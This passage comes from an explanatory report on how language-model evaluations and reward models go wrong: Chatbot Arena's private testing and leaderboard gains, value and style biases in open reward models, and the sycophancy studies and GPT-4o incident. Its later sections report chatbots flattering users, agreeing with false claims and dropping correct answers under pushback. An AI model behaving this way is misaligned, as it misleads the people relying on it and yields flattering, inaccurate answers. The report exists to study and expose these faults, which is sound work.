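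On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, which let readers compare the winning and losing answers to the same prompts. The Decoder reported that Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a reader who had trouble finding a Maverick answer that did not open by praising the user. The Arena then tested the public version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

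The score differences between many of these models were small, so the fall in rank makes the gap look larger than it was. Still, style control had lowered the experimental version by only three places. Length and markdown therefore probably explain only part of its advantage, and flattery and emoji, which the original style control did not count, may explain more. The published battles aren't enough to determine this, because the two versions may also have differed in ways that voters had good reason to prefer. The release also didn't include anything about how Meta had tuned the experimental version or how many others it had tried.

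The maintainers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, and that they were updating their own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 2026, a company that wanted a score for a model shortly before its public release had to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions were identical, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the versions turned out to differ, the Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard until it had retested it.

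### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported how many private versions Meta and others had been testing. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the rest worked at universities and a non-profit institute. In November 2024, the Cohere researchers had asked the Arena's maintainers why Cohere's open-weight model appeared so rarely in battles, and during those discussions they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model.

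The public data did not include these tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Their program asked each pair of models "Who are you?", followed by a trivial question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the ranking. The researchers used the replies to match anonymous models to companies. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Another 16 private models from Meta appeared on the separate leaderboard for images.

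These counts are approximate, because a model's output about who made it can be wrong, and 14 models remained unidentified. Meta's count may be unusually high because the period covered the run-up to Llama 4.

#### The gain from choosing the best score

A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one gains from luck alone. Suppose $N$ equally good versions get scores that vary by chance, with $F(x)$ as the probability that one score is at most $x$. The probability that all of them are at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, and the best score exceeds the average by

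$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^N\big)\,dx,$$

which is positive whenever $N$ is at least 2 and the scores vary at all. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two versions will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain. Their main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10. They then ran a test on the Arena itself, submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

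The Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

The Arena is right that fresh votes remove a gain due to luck. But a company also learns which version voters prefer, and the gain from choosing that version lasts. The Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on what voters favor. If they favor long and flattering answers, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick the one with the longest and most flattering answers, and new voters with the same tastes will confirm the choice.

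#### Unequal access to data

Each battle also gives the companies involved a prompt from a real user. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask for 20% of its data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The most frequently shown model from each of these two companies appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka's.

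The Arena objected that the study put open models at 8.8% of the total, when the official figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from what each side counted as open. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that are only open-weight, for a total of 38.6%. The Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this gives visitors a better experience.

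To test whether Arena data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the Arena's visitors. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. The objection is fair because, although Arena-Hard's rankings closely match the Arena's, training on Arena data could raise an AI judge's scores more than people's.

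#### Rules and retired models

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies. The Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. The 2024 policy described anonymous tests but did not mention testing many versions at once, and the Arena agreed to make that explicit.

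The study also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. This can distort the ranking, because a retired model's old votes still count while visitors' prompts keep changing. When the researchers simulated four models and retired one halfway through, the final order changed. The Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

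### What had changed by late 2026

The table compares the March 2024 policy with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

| Part | March 2024 | Mid-2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Public | Public | Public |
| Votes | 20% promised | All votes behind the ranking promised from 1 July | "A fraction of the data" |
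| Prompts and answers | 20% promised | Perhaps a portion, with users' consent | Included in the same "fraction" |
| Retired models | No full public list | Public list | Public list |
| Private tests | Allowed, with scores given only to the developer | Same, and several versions explicitly allowed | Same, but a score stays "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release |

The policy that LMArena (2025) issued on 8 September no longer included the promise to release every vote behind the ranking. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, had argued that releasing all the data would make the leaderboard fairer. The maintainers originally worried that developers would tune their models to the data, but companies with many models on the site already receive a large share of the prompts, so withholding the data mainly holds back their smaller competitors.

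The Arena has not adopted the study's two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many versions each company can test. Donations funded the Arena in 2024, but in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks (LMArena, 2025).

The Arena now explains changes to its methods in a public log. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported in May that the votes in these battles had two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. The maintainers corrected both by adding terms to the regression, as they had done for style. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* had hinted at the second bias in July 2025, when it showed that Gemini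 models did better in follow-up rounds if the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. In October 2026 the Arena also began using an LLM judge for one of its scores for AI agents, to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault.

### Were the hidden faults slower to come out?

Chatbot Arena is more open in some parts than in others. Its code is public, its votes and conversations are partly public, and the results of its private tests go only to the companies concerned.

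The faults in the private parts did not clearly take longer to find than those in the public parts. The maintainers reported the length effect 15 months after the launch, although conversations with votes had been available since 2023. Outsiders counted the private tests about a year after LMSYS announced that such tests were possible. Nobody has said when companies began testing many versions at once, so the real delay is unknown.

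The private faults took more work to find, and the findings about them are less certain. The length effect needed only a regression on existing data, and anyone can rerun it on the released battles. To count the private tests, Singh and colleagues had to question anonymous models for three months, and they knew to look partly because Cohere was a participant. No outsider can calculate how much Meta gained from testing 27 versions, because the Arena has not published those versions' scores.

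## Experiments on open-weight reward models

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena or query a commercial model as a judge, but the public has no access to the reward models used to train the leading commercial chatbots. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight reward models, which they can run on any text, retrain and examine internally. Some of their tests need only a reward model's scores, while others need its weights, its training data or the language model it started from.

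### RewardBench and its successor

Researchers had few ways to compare reward models until Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024. Before then, developers usually tested a reward model on held-out comparisons from earlier training projects. Accuracy on those tests could not rise much above 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed so often.

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with two answers. One answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the prompt right if the better answer has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models and published each model's score for every answer, so others could look for patterns. The best open model scored 96.9% on ordinary chat but only 76.8% on a harder set with trick questions.

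*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% at judging whether answers obeyed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

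A high benchmark score does not guarantee good results in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance after training. Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models.

One part of RewardBench 2 comes close to testing for arbitrary preferences by using questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that always gives "red" half a point more than "green" can therefore do well if it scores the wrong answers much lower, even though training on its scores can turn that half point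 into a strong preference for "red".

### Values inherited from the starting model

A chatbot can prefer some values to others, which matters more than whether it prefers red to green. Christian and colleagues had found "Love" at the top of one reward model's list and "Freedom" at the top of another's, so they tested whether this difference was part of a wider pattern.

The experiments used ten reward models from five developers, ranked between 3rd and 40th on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025. Four started from Google's Gemma 2: two Skywork models and a QRM model with 27 billion parameters each, and a GRM model with 2 billion. Six started from Meta's Llama 3 family: Skywork, QRM, URM, ArmoRM and GRM models with 8 billion parameters each, and another GRM model with 3 billion. The ten are not fully independent, because Skywork and the developer of GRM each made three of them.

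Exhaustive token search ranks every token in a reward model's vocabulary by its score as a one-word reply. Sampling a chatbot's replies would show only the answers that came up in the sample.

The main test used 54 prompts. Half asked for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, three endings (such as "of all time") and three ways of asking for a short reply. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computing, so the team scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One, the Big Two, lists agency words about individual goals ("success", "skills") and communion words about relationships ("love", "friends").

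On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the simpler explanation that each group scores certain words highly whatever the question. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues class as a medium effect.

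A search of the full vocabulary showed how this affects the highest-scoring answers, which training pushes a policy towards most strongly. The top ten tokens of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups therefore had more communion words than agency words at the top, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models.

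The results from the other dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, are less convincing. On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the "worst" prompts, as it should have. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way on both kinds of prompt, so they may reflect a tendency to rank certain words highly more than a value.

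#### How much preference data removes the slant

To see whether training could remove the difference, the researchers built their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and searched its full vocabulary.

With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's public collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a different collection, cut to sizes from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap. The team concluded that mitigating the gap required roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

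That number does not apply to every model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the Llama-based one. Two existing GRM models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves more of the starting model, so the amount of data may not be why the gap persisted.

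These experiments used small models and very short answers, so they don't show how far a chatbot trained on such scores would lean the same way. The chatbot might well get the slant from both its starting policy and its reward model. A developer who pairs a reward model with a policy from the same family, as Malik and colleagues recommend, trains a policy that already leans one way with a reward model that leans the same way.

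RewardBench scores don't show these differences in values. All ten models ranked in the top 40, and a developer choosing between them by accuracy would also have been choosing between sets of values without knowing it. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify the answer with a bug or factual error, and a model can get all of those right whether it puts love above freedom or below it, so detecting a value slant requires a test designed for it.

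### Whose opinions reward models reward

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) ran another deliberate test, using opinion surveys on seven open reward models. The models are now fairly old, since most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024. Some of the questions came from OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from American surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The reward model scores each possible answer $c$ to a question $q$, and the scores $r(q,c)$ become percentages:

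$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Elle then compared these percentages with the share of each group that chose each answer. For answers with a natural order, such as "not at all" to "very much", the measure is the Wasserstein distance $W$, which counts how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to match the other. With $N$ possible answers, alignment is the average over all questions of

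$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}.$$

Suppose a question has two answers and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The scores convert to 73% for that answer and 27% for the other. If a group of people is evenly split, 23% of the model's distribution has to move one step to match theirs, so the alignment is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77.

Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a collection of conversations and feedback from people in many countries, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. But the models tended to match the same groups best. On OpinionQA, their rankings of groups by alignment had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

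This ranking is hard to interpret because its consistency may partly result from how alignment is measured. A reward model that gives all answers nearly the same score shows almost no preference, but its percentages are nearly even, so it matches any group whose members disagree. In the two-answer example, such a model would have an alignment of almost 1. If people in some groups give more varied answers than people in others, several such models would all seem aligned with those groups.

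The tests for stereotypes avoid this problem because they count only which answer scores highest. UltraRM usually scored a stereotyped sentence above its opposite, while other models showed no clear preference. On questions about people from different groups, Beaver never chose "unknown", even though that is correct when the text doesn't give enough information to answer. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

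Elle also tried to change which opinions the reward models favored by adding a description of a person to the prompt, in three forms. The effects were tiny, and the models usually matched the intended group better without the description. This result suggests that a reward model's owner can't count on a prompt to fix a slant, whereas an LLM judge's owner can at least try rewriting its instructions.

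### Old biases in newer models

Fein and colleagues looked for known faults in five reward models. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2: three from Skywork's second series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, was older and built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

In a test with clear-cut material, newer models overcorrected for length and marked down long correct answers. The short correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. The wrong answers were about as long as the short correct ones, so length could hardly help a model choose between those two.

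To test for overconfidence, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should score plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and finally plain wrong answers, which mislead the reader more than hedged ones. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

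To test each reward model for sycophancy, the team used only questions where it had given the right option the highest score, and then added a user's suggestion to each one. The table shows how often each model favored the user's suggestion. It also shows the correlation between a model's preference for answers marked with low, medium or high confidence and whether the model was correct, before and after a correction described below.

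| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion | Confidence match before correction | After full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.271 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.350 | 0.129 |

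DeBERTa's 63.3% probably overstates its sycophancy. It initially chose the right answer to all of these questions, but it switched in about 40% of cases even when the user agreed with that answer, so almost any added sentence seems to change its choice. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case of sycophancy because it nearly always kept the right answer when the user supported it but switched more than half the time when the user did not.

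Developers had plenty of warning about these faults. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement that reward models of the time brought. Reports of sycophancy in preference models had been published by 2024 at the latest. DeBERTa came out in 2023, too early to show much about how developers responded. The other four models came out later, when the problems were well known. Their developers acted on length, though some overcorrected, but sycophancy remained common in all four. So a bias can persist for years after it becomes known, even when the models that show it are freely available.

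#### Two newly reported biases

Fein and colleagues also tested for position bias, which other researchers had studied in LLM judges but not in reward models. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so the order of competing answers cannot affect its scores, but the order of options within a multiple-choice question can. Moving the correct option between positions A and D produced deviations of 2 to 28%, depending on the model and position.

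The other bias is a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. The team took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each was according to ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. If $s_m(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, then

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}s_p(y\mid x)$$

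is high when the text is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. The researchers correlated this number with the reward. For each reward model the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but with some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction.

This test gives weaker evidence of bias than the others because it did not hold the content of the answers fixed. If one language model writes better answers than another, text typical of it should earn higher scores. Still, if a developer trains a policy against a reward model that gives higher scores to the policy's own style, scores could rise without the answers improving.

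### Which biases yield to correction

Length bias is the easiest bias to correct because length is easy to measure. Huang and colleagues treat a reward as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones, and subtract it. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. The method needs only a batch of scored answers and can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

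It assumes that long answers are no better on average than short ones, so it can remove credit that long answers deserve, as AlpacaEval's correction can. It also pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares a policy's answers with other answers to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues work inside the model. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, from which its last layer calculates the score. The team averages these lists over answers that have a feature, such as extra length, and over answers that lack it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

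$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the last layer calculates the score as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, the correction lowers it by $\alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}$ measures how many points the model gives for it.

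This reduced the length bias and the penalty for hedging in the models that had them, and the position bias in three of the five. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The team then tested the length correction in a setting closer to how developers use reward models, where each model picked the best of 64 answers to a math question. The correction raised the share of correct picks only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

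The table above shows that the same correction can help one model and harm another. Fully correcting for confidence doubled the match for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, apparently because it removed useful information about how certain those models were. A half-strength correction worked better for them. A developer would have to check the result for each model separately.

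The correction did not fix sycophancy. Whenever it made a model less likely to agree with users who were wrong, it also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right, or made it worse in some other way. The models seem to represent "the user said this" and "this is correct" in overlapping ways. Fein and colleagues group sensitivity to model style with sycophancy. Researchers can detect both faults with simple tests, but nobody has shown an easy way to remove them from a finished reward model, even with access to its weights.

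### Looking for causes and for unlisted biases

Researchers who also have a reward model's training data can study what the training taught it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained before and one after 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic were added to the training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, then calculated how many points each feature added to or took from the score. Other things being equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before the addition and 2.09 points higher after it. The unintended bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

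The trained model still scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of the pairs. Noise in the data probably explains some of these errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the model got wrong both before and after the additional training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the model got right both times. A researcher without the data would have seen the errors but could not have compared them with the human choices behind them.

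Revel and colleagues still had to decide in advance which 19 features to look for. *RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), looks for biases without such a list. A language model reads two answers and proposes a feature that may explain why the reward model scored one higher. The system then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

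GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both checks only 35 to 38% of the time on three open reward models. For smaller models that the researchers had trained on the results of earlier checks, the rate was 38 to 48%. The method can find a bias from scores alone, but it needs a great many scores for texts that the researchers have written themselves, and few outsiders could get those from a closed reward model.

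### Overfitting to public tests

Public tests also lose value if developers train on them, by accident or on purpose. Zhilin Wang (2025) argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that this is already happening to reward-model benchmarks.

The argument starts with a July 2025 Skywork model that has "40M" in its name. By its developers' own figures, it led on nearly all of the seven benchmarks they reported, but came slightly behind OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench. Wang found this consistency suspicious because results on some of the benchmarks hardly correlate with one another. Skywork had trained the model on 40 million comparisons that it did not release, so outsiders could not check them for test questions.

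Zhilin Wang found an indirect check in one part of JudgeBench, where every question ends with an instruction to write the letter of the chosen answer five times in a row. The instruction doesn't affect which answer is right, so deleting it and the repeated letters should not change a model's accuracy. Deleting them lowered the 40M model's accuracy from 80.5% to 66.9%, and that of four other Skywork models by between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

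The test set has only 154 questions, so the 40M model's drop amounts to 21 questions and the other models' drops to seven to nine. Wang concludes that the 40M model is substantially more overfitted to these questions than the others, but says only that benchmark data may have gone into its training. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2, which Fein and colleagues examined, is a different variant and lost 4.6 points.

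In 2024 Skywork published the 80,000 comparisons used to train its first series of reward models. Nathan Lambert, who leads RewardBench, found that some overlapped with the benchmark's questions, and Skywork released a second version without them. Because the data was public, an outsider could notice the problem, trace it and check the fix. Outsiders could only look for symptoms in the 40M model because its data was not public.

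Wang suggests labelling models by how much their developers release, and keeping some test questions secret. Secret questions would protect the ranking, but outsiders could not check the test for faults, just as they cannot check the private parts of Chatbot Arena. Developers could also overfit reward models to tests for bias. If a published test uses the words "I'm not entirely sure", a developer could train a reward model to accept answers that begin that way, while the model kept penalizing every other way of expressing doubt.

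### What carries over to closed reward models

None of the studies described here tested the reward model behind a leading commercial chatbot. Malik and colleagues report RewardBench 2 scores of 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, but they tested both as ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Those scores don't measure the reward models that Google and Anthropic used in training. *SEAL* also used open components, although one of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

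Closed reward models probably have similar faults. The standard method for building both open and closed reward models starts from an existing language model, which is the source of the slant that Christian and colleagues found. Larger size does not seem to help. When the team compared the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with size. Companies also rely on human preferences, and if annotators like confident or agreeable answers, a private reward model can learn that preference as easily as a public one.

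Other differences could make closed reward models better. A company may have far more than the 100,000 comparisons that narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and it can collect new ones to target a known fault. It can also combine several signals, for example by averaging the scores of two reward models. If only one of them gives half a point for an irrelevant feature, the average gives a quarter of a point. With $\beta$ equal to 4, as in the earlier example of training, the feature then makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely as before, instead of about seven times. But if both models learned from the same annotators or started from the same language model, they may share the bias, and averaging would not reduce it.

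The open models show that predicting a particular bias is risky. Length bias runs in opposite directions in older and newer reward models. Skywork trained its three models with the same procedure, but they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate a closed reward model's sycophancy from open ones, or be sure which way its length bias runs. They can reasonably expect it to have some biases of these kinds, and they know which tests its owner could run to measure them.

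## Developers' accounts of biased rewards in closed training

Most of what the public knows about biases in private reward models comes from the models' developers. Anthropic researchers published tests of one such model in 2023. OpenAI has since explained two odd changes in ChatGPT's behaviour. Journalists and outside researchers have added details that the companies left out.

### Anthropic's study of sycophancy

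In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) that the company had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The researchers worked at or with Anthropic, so they could use the preference model to score any answer they liked.

Outsiders could also have run the first tests. Five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

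To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection of comparisons that Anthropic had already published. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they show it equally, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. Even so, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

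The team then tested the preference model itself. They wrote or collected 266 misconceptions that a user might state before asking for a comment. For each one, the preference model scored an answer that agreed with the user and an answer that corrected the mistake. It scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

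These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The researchers used a related preference model to choose each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. The 95% therefore measures how well very persuasive flattery can score, and the rate in ordinary training was probably lower.

The effect on trained models was mixed. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. When the Claude 2 preference model picked from up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to suit the user, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating mistakes about a poem's author became more common, and so did biased feedback.

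Sharma and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the same preference model picked less sycophantic answers. Elle later had little success using prompts to change which opinions open reward models favored, so prompting may correct some biases but not others.

Anthropic released the test questions and the code but kept the preference model private. Other researchers could repeat the chatbot tests and the regression, but they could not check the 95% and 45% figures.

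Researchers have also questioned the study's explanation of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one of several causes, and noted that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that many later papers attributed sycophancy to preference training without testing the earlier stages. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training.

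After instruction training, in which a model learns from example conversations, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise came during a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training, when OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%.

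This is good evidence that preference data does not cause all sycophancy, but it does not rule out reward models like Claude 2's as a cause. The three open models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Their instruction data may also have included answers from other chatbots already trained on preferences, in which case some of the sycophancy would have come from those chatbots.

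*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people in three collections of human preferences slightly favoured answers that validated the user. The size of the effect varied between collections, and it was often largest where the user deserved agreement. The effect in a company's own preference data might be stronger or weaker than in any of these.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With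 Reality*, the New York Times investigation that reported this exchange, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

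OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave little detail about the training. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it described the reward signals and the tests. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that the problem had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

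#### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and the result depends on the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

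A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

and a flattering answer gets 0.4 points less than a plain one from the primary signal but 1 point more from the thumbs signal. If $w$ is 0.1, the flattering answer ends up 0.26 points behind. If $w$ is 0.4, it ends up 0.16 points ahead. Neither signal has changed, but training now pushes the model the other way. The switch happens when $w$ passes about 0.29.

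OpenAI has not published its real weights or said how many signals it uses. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes that had each looked useful alone may have caused the problem together. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, which sometimes made the flattery worse. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

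#### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The results looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group liked the new version.

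The A/B test was a poor check on this bias because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs signal. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also prefer a flattering model in an A/B test. *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same problem, because GPT-4o-mini marked answers both in training and in the final test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said launching it was the wrong decision.

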